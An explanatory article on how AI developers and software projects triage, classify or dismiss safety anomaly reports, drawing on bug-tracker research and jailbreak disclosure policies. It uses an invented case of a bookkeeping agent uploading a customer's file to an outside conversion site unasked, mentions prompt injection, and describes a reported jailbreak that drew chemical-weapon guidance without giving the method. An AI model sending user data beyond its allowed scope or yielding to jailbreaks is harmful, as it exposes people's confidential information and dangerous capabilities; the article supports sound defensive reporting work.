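# How safety-relevant anomaly reports are triaged or dismissed in AI development

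## What is an anomaly report, and what happens after someone files one?

An anomaly report is a message from a person or an automated monitor about something unexpected that an AI system did and that may matter for safety. For example, a user might report that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, or an employee might report that a model worked around a restriction during testing. Someone at the developer then triages the report, which means making the first decisions about it, including whether it is valid, what kind of problem it describes, how serious the problem is, who should handle it and what happens next.

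Software projects have handled bug reports in this way for decades. Researchers can study the process because many projects keep a public issue tracker, a database of reports and their status. AI developers are harder to observe. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reporting systems for AI, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive. Outsiders have to piece the process together from published policies, company postmortems and the accounts of people who filed reports.

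In an invented example, a small firm sells a bookkeeping assistant built on another company's model, which makes the firm an integrator. The assistant is an agent, a model that can use tools and take several steps on its own. A customer asks it to turn a spreadsheet into a PDF, and it uploads the file to a free conversion website. The customer gets the PDF and suspects nothing. Two days later, an engineer at the firm notices the upload in the logs, finds no instruction to do it, and decides to tell the model's developer.

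### Who reports, and through which channel

The engineer may have nowhere to send a report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 8% of companies that provide the underlying models lacked one. But a large developer may have several channels, and Longpre and Zhu's team found that two or three email addresses for different kinds of report can confuse even experienced researchers.

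Ordinary users, the developer's employees and red-teamers, who deliberately look for failures, use the same channels as integrators. Some red-teamers work for the developer, some under contract and some independently. Automated monitors also generate reports, usually by alerting staff when a transcript or network log matches a pattern. The table lists the usual channels, though practice differs between developers.

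| Channel | Who mostly uses it | What it tends not to record |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button | Users | Events outside the conversation; the reason for the complaint, if the user leaves the comment box empty |
| Support desk | Users, integrators | The exact input, model version and settings |
| Safety mailbox | Integrators, independent red-teamers | Anything the sender did not think to include |
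| Bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a published scope) | Red-teamers | Problems outside that scope |
| Code repository | Integrators, other programmers | Private data that the reporter cannot post in public |
| Internal chat | Employees, automated monitors | An owner, a status and a final decision |

One advantage of the feedback button is that it can give engineers the conversation itself. In its September 2025 postmortem of three bugs, Anthropic explained that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*). A triager may therefore be unable to view a conversation that an integrator describes by email.

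Developers told Longpre and Zhu's team that they need the model's version, the user's location and the access route (the website, the programming interface or another firm's product), but most forms collect only the model's name. In the invented case, the access route matters a great deal because the bookkeeping firm supplies its own instructions and tools, so a triager who tries the request in the developer's own chat app is testing a different system.

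Many companies offer only an email address for reports. According to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, this gives outside testers no way to stay anonymous while tracking whether the developer has reproduced and fixed the flaw, and it doesn't help the developer sort incoming reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, argues that outsiders often have no way at all to report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It also argues that developers use opaque criteria to grade the jailbreak reports they do accept.

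Employees are closer to the people who can act, but a remark in a chat channel still has to be entered in a tracker. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The company released the six incidents with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose concerning behaviour by its models.

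### From intake to resolution

Intake is the step at which someone turns a message into an entry in the issue tracker. A true report can be lost here before anyone has judged it. Suppose the engineer writes to the support desk. A support agent sees that the file conversion worked, replies with a link to the documentation on tool permissions, and closes the ticket, so nobody who works on the model hears about the report.

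If the message does reach a triager, the triager does a validity check, asking whether the event happened as described and whether it counts as a fault, and often tries to reproduce it. Here the triager runs the request ten times, and each time the agent converts the file without sending it anywhere. The report may well end there, marked "cannot reproduce". It is hard to tell how often anyone tries to reproduce a reported event. Saha and Chaparro (2025), in *Decoding the Issue Resolution Process in Practice via Issue Report Analysis*, read 356 reports about the Firefox browser and found a recorded attempt at reproduction in only 13.2% of them. In the rest, developers may have skipped the step or discussed it in a chat tool that leaves no record in the tracker.

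Classification determines which team reads the report. For AI systems, the main distinction is between security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to breach a system's confidentiality (by reading secret information), integrity (by making unauthorised changes) or availability (by stopping it from running). A behavioural flaw is unwanted behaviour by a model, and it need not involve an attacker or a defect in the code. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

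The uploaded spreadsheet could be either. The agent may have read a web page containing hidden instructions to send files to that site, an attack known as prompt injection, in which case an attacker has breached confidentiality. Or the agent may have picked the conversion site as the quickest way to make a PDF. In that case there was no attacker, but the customer's accounts are on the same stranger's server.

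Published policies treat the two readings very differently. Among the policies that mention AI problems, Piao and colleagues counted nine that accept reports of improper data access and none that exclude them. Three accept reports of jailbreaks and eight exclude them, while one accepts reports of hallucination, where a model makes things up, and six exclude them. These counts are small but consistent. Some developers have a separate channel for reports that the security team does not accept. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* directs concerns about model safety to a different mailbox. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google directs reports of jailbreaks and alignment issues to the feedback functions in its products instead of its bounty. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty in March for safety problems that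 do not qualify as vulnerabilities, and its safety and security teams may pass reports to each other. Without such a handover, a real problem can be missed because a security triager correctly finds no vulnerability and closes the report as out of scope.

Many reporting schemes also separate incidents, in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has already occurred, from hazards, which are conditions that may lead to an incident. The spreadsheet has left the firm's network, so this is an incident. If the firm's firewall had blocked the upload, the agent would have acted the same way, but the report would describe a hazard and would probably look less urgent.

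That affects the next two ratings, severity (how much harm the problem could do) and priority (how soon the organisation intends to work on it). At Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a rotating group of engineering managers and quality-assurance staff assign both. A triager who rates the upload by its effect on one small customer will rate it low. The same behaviour in an agent with access to patient records would deserve one of the highest ratings, but no hospital has reported it. A low severity rating leads to a low priority, and the report can then sit in the backlog until the developer retires the model.

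The triager also checks whether the tracker already contains a report of the same problem. Suppose an entry from the spring describes an agent that sent a file to the wrong address because of a fault in the code that handles links. If the triager merges a similar-looking new report into that entry, the new report takes on its "fixed" status, even if it has a different cause. Merging is still valuable when done well. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that reports from individuals bring new insights about safety, and that aggregating them makes them actionable. Forty reports of an odd upload from different integrators suggest a tendency more strongly than one report does, and a tracker that merges entries without keeping count loses that information.

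Then somebody has to take responsibility for the problem. The team that trained the model can blame the tool that gave the agent access to the open web, while the team that built the tool can blame the model's choice of site. Both can blame the integrator, whose instructions never ruled out outside services. All of them have a reasonable argument, and they can keep passing the report to one another until the engineer stops asking about it.

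Whoever closes the report gives it a resolution, a label such as fixed, duplicate, won't fix, cannot reproduce or out of scope. The label records a decision, which may be mistaken. Premature closure means closing a report while the problem it describes is real and unresolved. Even a report labeled "fixed" can be closed prematurely. For example, a developer might add an instruction against using that particular conversion site, and the agent might find another the following week.

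The Firefox reports often returned to earlier stages, although textbooks tend to present the process as a straight line. Saha and Chaparro counted 187 moves from code review back to implementation and 73 from verification back to implementation. Only 41% of the reports recorded any verification of the solution. AI developers have an extra reason to return to closed reports, since a new version of a model can bring back an old behaviour. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers keep the evidence from each accepted report and rerun it periodically.

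The integrator cannot see the tracker, and so is badly placed to ask for the report to be reopened. In conventional software disclosure, according to the same paper, a person whose report the vendor rejects can only publish the problem and campaign for recognition. The bug bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer appeals or mediation, but someone who writes to a support desk has no right to either.

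### How a model's behaviour differs from a software bug

Any of these losses could happen to an ordinary bug report. Models add further difficulties, and the first is that the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs. If the agent uploads the file with probability *r* on each run, the chance of seeing no upload in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If the upload happens in one run in twenty, ten runs will all come out clean about 60% of the time, so the triager's failed attempt to reproduce it was weak evidence against the report. The triager would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once. If it happens in one run in a thousand, the triager would need about 3,000 runs, but a product that handles 100,000 such requests a day would still leak about 100 files a day.

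Longpre and Appel recommend that a report on a model's outputs include how often the bad output appears. Few developers publish a minimum frequency. OpenAI's safety bounty does for one class of problem, requiring that an attack that hijacks a user's agent work at least 50% of the time. This threshold filters out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in three. An attacker who can try such an attack three times will succeed at least once in about 70% of cases.

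The developer may also have no specification to check the behaviour against. A program that adds up an invoice wrongly is plainly broken, but the developer may never have written down whether an agent may use an outside website to convert a file. Cattell and colleagues would judge flaws against the model card, which describes a model's purpose and limits, but they note that some cards are extensive and others sparse. They add that everybody expects learned systems to make some mistakes. A spam filter's maker cares little about one junk email that gets through but a great deal about a repeatable way to get past the filter. Other events are unacceptable even once. Whoever assesses a report must judge where it falls on that range, and can easily answer that "the model is supposed to do that". In Piao and colleagues' study, seven vendors gave expected behaviour as a reason for excluding AI problems,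 and eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact.

Finally, the fault may not be in any single line of code. The agent's habit may come from the numerical weights that training produced, and fixing it may mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose. A triager cannot assume this, though, because sometimes the cause is ordinary software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 2026, covers complaints that the company's coding agent had got worse. Engineers began investigating in early March, but at first they could hardly distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problem.

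The complaints had three causes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did. A caching bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. And a new line in the system prompt, the instructions a product gives its model, capped the length of replies and made the model's code worse. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The caching bug had got through human and automated code review and several kinds of test. The complaints were about quality, not safety, but a triager looking into a handful of odd file uploads would also have to sort through several possible causes.

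### The two triage errors

A triager can act on a false alarm or dismiss a valid report. Cattell and colleagues describe how both errors happen with AI. A submitter may present examples that look damning but come from a biased sample, and a vendor may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can verify.

Investigating a false alarm takes engineers' time, but it can still be the right decision. An investigation is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the report is true, *H* is the harm that acting on it would prevent, and *C* is the work needed to investigate it. Suppose one in twenty of a team's reports is true and each investigation takes two days of work. Investigating every report is worthwhile if a true problem would do more than forty days' worth of damage. Nineteen out of twenty investigations will still find no problem,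 so a sound policy will feel like a waste of time to the people carrying it out.

Triagers rarely find out when they have dismissed a true report. The tracker shows a closed entry with a plausible label, just as it would for a false alarm. The mistake surfaces only if the problem causes visible harm, someone reports it again, or someone goes back to test closed entries. Triagers do hear regularly about false alarms they accepted, so a team that learns from this feedback will probably become stricter than it should be. Research can miss wrongful dismissals too. Saha and Chaparro drew their sample from reports that Mozilla had marked as resolved and fixed, so it cannot show how many true reports Mozilla turned away.

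Anthropic's engineers did get past their early doubts. The company credits users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online, whereas the bookkeeping firm has only one line in a log.

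## Which reports get acted on, and does it depend on who sends them?

Reproducible examples helped Anthropic's engineers, and research on software bugs confirms that the content of a report matters. It also finds that developers are more likely to fix a bug when someone with a good track record reports it. This may be because experienced people write better reports, or because developers pay more attention to people they know. The bookkeeping firm can improve its report, but it has no contacts at the model's developer.

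### Reputation and distance at Microsoft

In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (2010), Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues studied bug reports about Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to be fixed if the person who reported them had a better reputation, or if the people handling them were on the same team or worked near one another.

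Reputation has a narrow meaning in this research. It is a score computed from a person's record in the bug database:

reputation = (the person's earlier reports that led to a fix) / (all the person's earlier reports + 1)

Adding 1 to the denominator keeps people with very few reports from getting a high score. Someone with one report and one fix scores 0.5, while someone with 100 reports and 100 fixes scores 0.99. A first-time reporter scores zero, the same as someone who has sent 100 reports that led to no fixes.

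The Microsoft researchers found that reassignment isn't always a bad sign, because a report may need to change hands several times to reach the person best able to fix the bug. In *Not My Bug!* (2011), Guo, Zimmermann and the same co-authors then examined why reports are reassigned. They sorted the employees' written answers into categories, read 50 Vista reports that had each been reassigned more than five times, and analysed the entire Vista bug database. The median report changed hands twice, and 90% did so five times or fewer. The most common reason was that people were looking for the root cause, which often lay in a different component from the one where the symptom appeared. Employees also mentioned unclear ownership, poor reports, disagreement about the right fix and attempts to balance workloads.

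Some reports went from one person to another and straight back, and their chance of being fixed depended on when this happened. When it happened at the start of triage, the chance was 11% higher than for the average report that looped back at some point. Employees explained that a developer had often returned the report to a tester, who added better steps for reproducing the bug. When it happened at the end, the chance was 4% lower than that average, because by then people were usually arguing about whether to fix the bug at all. Employees in a later survey thought that, on average, only 17.6% of reassignments did any harm.

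So a reply asking the bookkeeping firm for the exact input would be a good sign. It would also require a reporting channel that allows replies, and a thumbs-down button usually doesn't.

Guo and Zimmermann also modelled which reports were reassigned more than five times. If the reporter and the first person assigned to the bug had the same manager, the odds of this were about 41% lower, with the other factors held constant. Working in the same building lowered them by about 23%. Reputation had a smaller effect. If the score entered the model on its natural scale, raising it from zero to nearly one lowered the odds by only about 15%. These figures don't show whether a report led to a fix. A report can also have few reassignments because it stays in one person's queue, as many low-severity Vista bugs did.

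Microsoft's employees could enter bugs in the database themselves, but quality-assurance staff usually vetted customers' reports first. The database therefore contains little information about customers whose reports the staff rejected.

### What developers need and what reporters can supply

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just and colleagues, 2008) surveyed developers and bug reporters from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 156 responses from developers and 310 from reporters. It asked developers which three items in a report had helped them most, and reporters which three were hardest to provide. The table gives the results for some of the items, as percentages of the people who had used or supplied each one.

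| Item in the report | Developers who put it among the three most helpful | Reporters who put it among the three hardest to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case that triggers the bug | 51% | 75% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% |
| Screenshots | 26% | 8% |
| Code examples | 14% | 43% |
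| Severity | 0% | 5% |

Developers most wanted the report items that take the most work to produce. The researchers ranked the items by how helpful developers found them and by how often reporters supplied them, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.035). But what reporters thought developers needed correlated strongly with what developers found helpful (0.839), so the reporters knew what to send but often couldn't produce it. These reporters had each filed at least 25 reports, and first-time reporters probably do worse.

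This limits how much advice to reporters can help. The bookkeeping firm may know that the developer wants a reliable way to trigger the upload, but if the upload happens in one run in twenty, the firm can't write steps that always produce it. One developer in the survey wrote that a bug with more than an hour of setup would have to be quite serious to get attention. The effort of investigation, *C*, depends partly on the report, and it is high when the report leaves the triager to do dozens of runs.

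Bettenburg and colleagues also examined 50,000 reports from each of the three projects. Reports with stack traces were more likely to lead to a fix, and fixed reports tended to be easier to read than those that developers rejected or set aside. Part of the effect of stack traces may come from the bugs themselves, because crashes produce stack traces and are also easier to locate and harder to dismiss than vaguely described odd behaviour.

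*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the paper, analysed 175 comments from survey participants. One participant had seen developers close reports immediately because they weren't in English, without asking anyone to translate them. Seven reporters complained that they never heard back. Several developers said they pay more attention to reporters they know from earlier reports, online chats or conferences. One added that developers give more attention to even a vague report from a well-known person with a good history, and spend longer trying to reproduce it.

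### Do the findings hold outside Microsoft?

*Bug-fix Time Prediction Models* (Bhattacharya and Neamtiu, 2011) most clearly disputes the idea that a reporter's reputation affects whether developers fix their bugs. Across 512,474 reports from Firefox, Thunderbird, Seamonkey, Eclipse and Chrome, the correlation between a reporter's reputation and the percentage of their bugs that developers fixed ranged from 0.02 in Eclipse to 0.15 in Chrome. The paper concludes that open-source developers give every bug equal attention, whoever reports it.

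That result is odd because, under the definition used at Microsoft, a person's reputation nearly equals the percentage of their bugs that developers fixed, so the two should correlate strongly no matter how triagers behave. A correlation near zero suggests that Bhattacharya and Neamtiu measured something else. They say their score counts bugs that a developer "has opened and fixed", which might mean bugs that the same person both reported and repaired. Most people who report bugs never repair one. The paper is therefore weak evidence that reputation doesn't matter.

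Other studies of open-source projects agree more closely with the Microsoft findings. *A Conceptual Replication Study on Bugs that Get Fixed* (Wang and Kagdi, 2018) repeated the Microsoft analysis on four projects. The factors that most affected whether a bug was fixed were the reporter's reputation, the assigned developer's reputation, and the number of comments. Comments are added after a report is filed, so they can't help a triager reading it for the first time. Using only information available at the start, the study's model predicted fixes with precision and recall of 60% to 70%. Precision is the share of predicted fixes that happened, and recall is the share of actual fixes that the model predicted.

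In the thesis behind that replication, *What makes bugs get fixed in open source software?*, Wang (2016) also built a model from the words in the reports. It had better recall than the model that used reputation and similar features. This is only weak evidence that content matters more than the sender, because the text included later comments, in which developers may already have been discussing a fix.

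Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues (2013), in *Categorizing Bugs with Social Networks*, measured a reporter's standing by how central they were in a network of contributors during the month before the report. The network linked two people whenever one assigned a bug to the other or added the other to a report's mailing list. The data covered 287,540 resolved reports from Firefox, Thunderbird, Eclipse and NetBeans. In three of these projects, people who reported bugs that were fixed were more central than people whose reports had other outcomes. In Firefox, 54% of fixed reports came from someone in the main connected group of contributors, compared with 28% of duplicates, 11% of invalid reports and 4% of incomplete ones.

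In Eclipse, the relationship was reversed, and fixed bugs came from less central people. Developers fixed 65% of the resolved reports for Eclipse, a tool for programmers, compared with 17% for Firefox. Zanetti and colleagues suggest that Eclipse has stricter reporting procedures and more technically skilled users. If most reports are usable, a triager learns little from the sender's name. A chatbot with millions of users probably receives a mix of reports closer to Firefox's, where about 78% of resolved reports were duplicate, invalid or incomplete.

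### Better reports or better access?

Experienced reporters can recognise a real bug, describe it well and send it to the right team. This raises the probability *p* that a report is true and lowers the effort *C* of investigating it, so a triager has good reason to favour them. Access is a different advantage, because a reporter who knows someone on the team can message them, explain what is missing and ask again next week, while a stranger with an identical report can't. Zanetti and colleagues acknowledge that either experience or access could explain their data.

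The reputation score is based on past fixes, so it can't be used to tell whether developers fixed someone's earlier bugs because of that person's careful work or as a favour to a friend.

Distance is more informative. In Guo and Zimmermann's model, sharing a manager or a building still made a difference after accounting for reputation. They attribute this to face-to-face conversation, which would be a form of access. But a tester on the same team also knows the component better and is more likely to send the report to the right person. The building effect is harder to explain by expertise, although teams that work on related code may well have neighbouring offices.

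The developer who described spending longer on vague reports from well-known people offers more direct evidence. A vague report is by definition a poor one, so its quality can't explain the extra time. The developer is relying on the sender's history instead. That may be sensible, but a stranger who sends an equally vague report about an equally real bug will get less help.

Pride may also affect which reports get acted on. Seven of the open-source maintainers interviewed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) brought up "software ego", a defensive reaction to hearing about faults in their own code, and one described feeling attacked. Maintainers also wanted a way to rate the credibility of people who send reports. Such a rating would save them time, but it would also make a newcomer's lack of history more visible.

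Researchers could settle much of this by sending triagers identical reports under different names, or by hiding the names on half of the incoming reports and comparing the decisions. None of these studies ran such an experiment. They analysed existing records or asked people for their opinions.

Another weakness of the records is that a report counts as good only if it led to a fix. If developers wrongly close many true reports from strangers, the database will show that strangers' reports seldom lead to fixes, and a researcher could easily conclude that strangers write bad reports. The evidence that the sender's standing predicts the outcome is fairly strong, but nobody knows how much of the effect comes from access.

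### Reporting a jailbreak to an AI developer

No comparable statistics exist for AI developers, so the evidence comes from published policies and from people who have tried to report something. Two of those people, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, wrote the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, published in August 2026. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Both report jailbreaks themselves, so their account is first-hand, but it covers only the reporters' side, and they would benefit from the changes they propose.

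In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works consistently on many kinds of harmful request. The email went to the address that the company's bug bounty page lists for reports about model behaviour. It contained screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

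The report described a serious problem and included evidence, so poor quality is unlikely to explain why xAI didn't reply. Someone there may have read the message and fixed the problem without answering. Nobody the company knew sent it the same report, so we can't tell from this case whether a familiar name would have helped.

Gleave's experience comes closer to a comparison. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they had to approach people on the relevant teams personally to draw attention to their findings. The developers listened, but disputed how severe the problems were and set their own timetables for updating safeguards. The article supports the explanation that access matters, but it gives no counts of reports that would measure the effect.

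According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies run bounties that researchers can join only by applying, being accepted and signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would give attackers the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to restrictions that never expire. The agreements also do not make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

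Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they can tell other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic created it because of outside pressure, after concern about the model's cyber capabilities reportedly led the US government to suspend access to it.

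Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. The article quotes Google's reason, which is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This is partly reasonable, because a security programme usually assumes that a team can repair one fault and close the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Slow repairs are also a poor reason to give reporters a worse form. When the two tried the thumbs-down button that Google offers instead, they could label a response as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it. They got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report.

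The article also suggests that a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report because a written record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. The incentive is real, but the article gives no example of a developer ignoring a report for this reason.

Reporting problems extend beyond the largest developers. Piao and colleagues found that 64% of the AI vendors they studied had a reporting channel and 40% paid bounties, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI issues in their published policies. An engineer who finds a vendor's reporting form will therefore often not know whether it accepts reports about a model's behaviour. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel.

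Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Of the vendor policies that mentioned AI, 67% included one, compared with 18% of the others. But testing for harmful outputs can break a developer's usage rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the safe harbour may not clearly apply where the policy excludes jailbreaks.

### What this means for ordinary users and small integrators

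An ordinary user has no record of earlier reports, no contacts at the developer and often no channel except a feedback button. Such a user also probably can't supply a test case. If triagers treat these reports the way Firefox's developers seem to have treated reports from strangers, they won't act on most of them, and in some cases they will be right not to.

A small integrator is in a better position because it controls its own instructions and tools and can rerun the request. Suppose the bookkeeping firm runs the conversion 200 times, sees ten uploads, and sends the developer the transcripts with the model version and settings. Its report now comes with evidence, as Barton-Cooper's did. The firm has already done most of the time-consuming work of investigating the report, so the triager has much less need to rely on the sender's name. But few small firms will spend several days on this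 for someone else's model, particularly if they expect an automated reply.

Developers with crowded inboxes will be tempted to sort reports by sender. Zanetti and colleagues tested this idea by training a classifier on nine measures of the reporter's position in the network, without using the report's content. In Thunderbird, 90.3% of the reports it labelled valid were valid, but it found only 38.9% of all valid reports. The researchers proposed moving the remaining reports to a separate queue for moderation, which is much safer than closing them. But if nobody reviews that queue, about six in ten valid reports will stay there indefinitely.

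A sender's track record is evidence of whether a report is true, but almost no evidence of how much harm the problem would do. Suppose a well-known red-teamer has a 50% chance of being right about a problem that would do ten days' worth of damage, and a stranger has a 5% chance of being right about one that would do a thousand days' worth. A queue sorted by reputation would put the red-teamer's report first, even though the expected benefit of investigating it is five days, compared with fifty for the stranger's.

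## Why do safety problems get filed under the wrong category?

A reporter's good reputation helps little if the report goes to the wrong team. The report's category determines which team receives it and which rules apply. The reporter may pick the category from a menu, or a triager may assign it at intake. If the developer classes the bookkeeping assistant's upload as a security vulnerability, security engineers will look at it, probably against a deadline, and the firm may earn a bounty. If the developer classes it as a behavioural flaw, it may go to the people who train the model, who may have no deadline and no budget for paying reporters. If a support agent records it as a request for a setting that blocks outside websites, a product manager will weigh it against other feature requests.

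### How often is the category wrong?

For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller checked the categories of 7,401 reports from five open-source Java projects by hand. Kim Herzig read every report and its comments, looked at the code change if the problem was still unclear, and used written rules to decide what kind of work had resolved it. Sascha Just then classified the 3,093 reports that seemed to be in the wrong category, without seeing Herzig's answers. The two disagreed on 340 and settled those together, and the whole process took 725 hours.

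They concluded that 42.6% of the reports were in the wrong category. Nobody rechecked the reports whose category Herzig had accepted, so the true figure could be higher under the study's own rules. The table shows the results for the three main categories.

| Category in the tracker | Reports in the wrong category | Reports that really described bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| Feature request | 24.7% | 2.8% |
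| Improvement request | 61.2% | 2.3% |

About a third of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such as a request for an improvement (9.0%) or a gap in the documentation (5.1%). Few real bugs were filed as feature or improvement requests.

*Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) found the same pattern in a manual check of 11,295 "bug" reports that developers had linked to code changes. In the median project, 42.3% of these reports were not bugs, while only about 2.4% of real bugs had another label. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (Asad, Yasir and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check more than 55,000 "bug" reports from five research datasets and found that an average of 34.82% per dataset were not bugs.

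Other estimates are much lower. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) put the error rate in its own data at roughly 10% to 15%, and cited an estimate of about 1% for the MySQL database project. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a bug. Under Herzig's rules, a report of excessive memory use is an improvement request if the cause is an inefficient algorithm, but a user whose computer ran out of memory would probably call the problem a bug.

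Herzig and colleagues suspect that many reports are mislabeled because the reporter chooses the category but usually knows the least about the code. Many trackers also select "bug" by default. The developer who fixes the problem learns what it was, but by then has little reason to correct the label.

The available categories matter too. In the three projects that used the Jira issue tracker, between 0% and 9% of feature requests were in the wrong category. In the other two, which used Bugzilla, the figures were 57% and 60%. By default, Bugzilla offered only "bug" and "feature request", so people with a documentation problem had to file it as one or the other.

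Asad and colleagues saw something similar when they tested language models on Herzig's data. A model that had to choose from a short list of categories, such as bug, feature, documentation and question, found 98% of the real bugs, but only 61% of the reports it labeled as bugs were real bugs. With 13 categories and revised instructions, 83% of its bug labels were right, but it found only 88% of the real bugs. A developer may therefore prefer the short list if missing a real problem is much worse than reading a false alarm.

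Every report in Herzig's study had led to a fix, even those filed under the wrong category. A wrong category can do more damage when it determines whether a specialist reads the report.

### Security problems in the ordinary queue

Software engineers at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, marked the bug reports they thought concerned security, and a security team could then check those. In *Identifying Security Fault Reports via Text Mining*, Gegick, Rotella and Xie (2009) looked for security problems among the reports the engineers had not marked.

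An engineer might notice that a system crashes when someone enters too much text in the username field, and report it as a crash. A security specialist would ask whether an attacker could use the same input to take the system down or break into it. In the conference version of the study, Gegick, Rotella and Xie (2010) attribute such mistakes partly to reporters' lack of security knowledge. Security teams also have too little time and money to examine every fault in a database, as Gegick, Xie and colleagues (2009) point out in *Which Faults are Security Faults?*

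The Cisco researchers trained a statistical model on the wording of four years of reports to estimate the probability that a report concerned security. They then gave the security team a sample of reports that engineers had marked as ordinary. At least two specialists independently read each report without knowing the model's estimates, and they confirmed that some described security problems. Cisco kept the number confidential, so the study doesn't show how common the mistake was.

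Here, precision is the share of flagged reports that concern security, and recall is the share of all security reports that the model flags. Specialists spend time on false alarms when precision is low, and security problems stay in the ordinary queue when recall is low. Raising the probability threshold for flagging a report usually improves precision but worsens recall.

With a high threshold, Cisco's model had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 21.1%. It found nearly four in five of the hidden security reports, but the specialists had to read about four false alarms for each real one. When the researchers retrained the model on labels that the security team had corrected, precision rose to 60.0% and recall stayed about the same (75.0%). These percentages may rest on very few cases. Finding seven of nine security reports in the first test and three of four in the second would give the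 same recall figures, and the researchers acknowledge that they had little data.

The original model failed on three other Cisco products, where its precision was only 3.7%. Those products had different kinds of security faults, which people described in different words. Newer methods may transfer better. *Security Bug Report Prediction Within and Across Projects* (2025) found that BERT, an early language model, clearly outperformed an older technique on projects it hadn't trained on. But BERT still averaged only 62% on a measure that combines recall with the share of ordinary reports that a model correctly doesn't flag.

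*Data Quality Matters* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of how many security reports people miss. Six reviewers with security experience, four of them Huawei employees, reread about 45,000 reports from the Chromium browser and four other open-source projects. Three people judged each report independently. The reviewers found at least 749 security reports that had been filed as ordinary, and no ordinary reports filed as security. In Chromium, correcting the labels raised the number of security reports from 192 to 808.

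Some of these judgements are debatable. The reviewers counted many memory leaks and crashes as security problems because attackers often exploit such faults, but these particular ones may not have been exploitable. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that avoids this difficulty by starting from publicly confirmed vulnerabilities. It found that 32% of the Linux kernel's vulnerabilities and 62% of MySQL's from 2006 to 2011 had first appeared in the bug tracker as ordinary bugs.

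So people too often label security problems as bugs. One likely reason is that "bug" is often the default, and a report gets the security label only if someone recognises it as a security problem. The same probably happens to reports about an AI model's behaviour, because it takes some expertise to see that an odd upload might be an attack.

Software can help with the search, but even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when security reports are rare. In *Identifying Security Bug Reports Based on Report Titles and Noisy Data*, Pereira and Christiansen trained models on about 1.07 million bug titles from Microsoft. Using only the titles, their best model found 93.5% of security reports and wrongly flagged 7.35% of the others. About half of the titles in that dataset concerned security, compared with about 2% of Chromium's reports after the correction. If 2% of 10,000 reports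 concerned security, the model would, at the same error rates, correctly flag about 187 of the 200 security reports but also flag about 720 ordinary ones, so only about 21% of the flagged reports would concern security.

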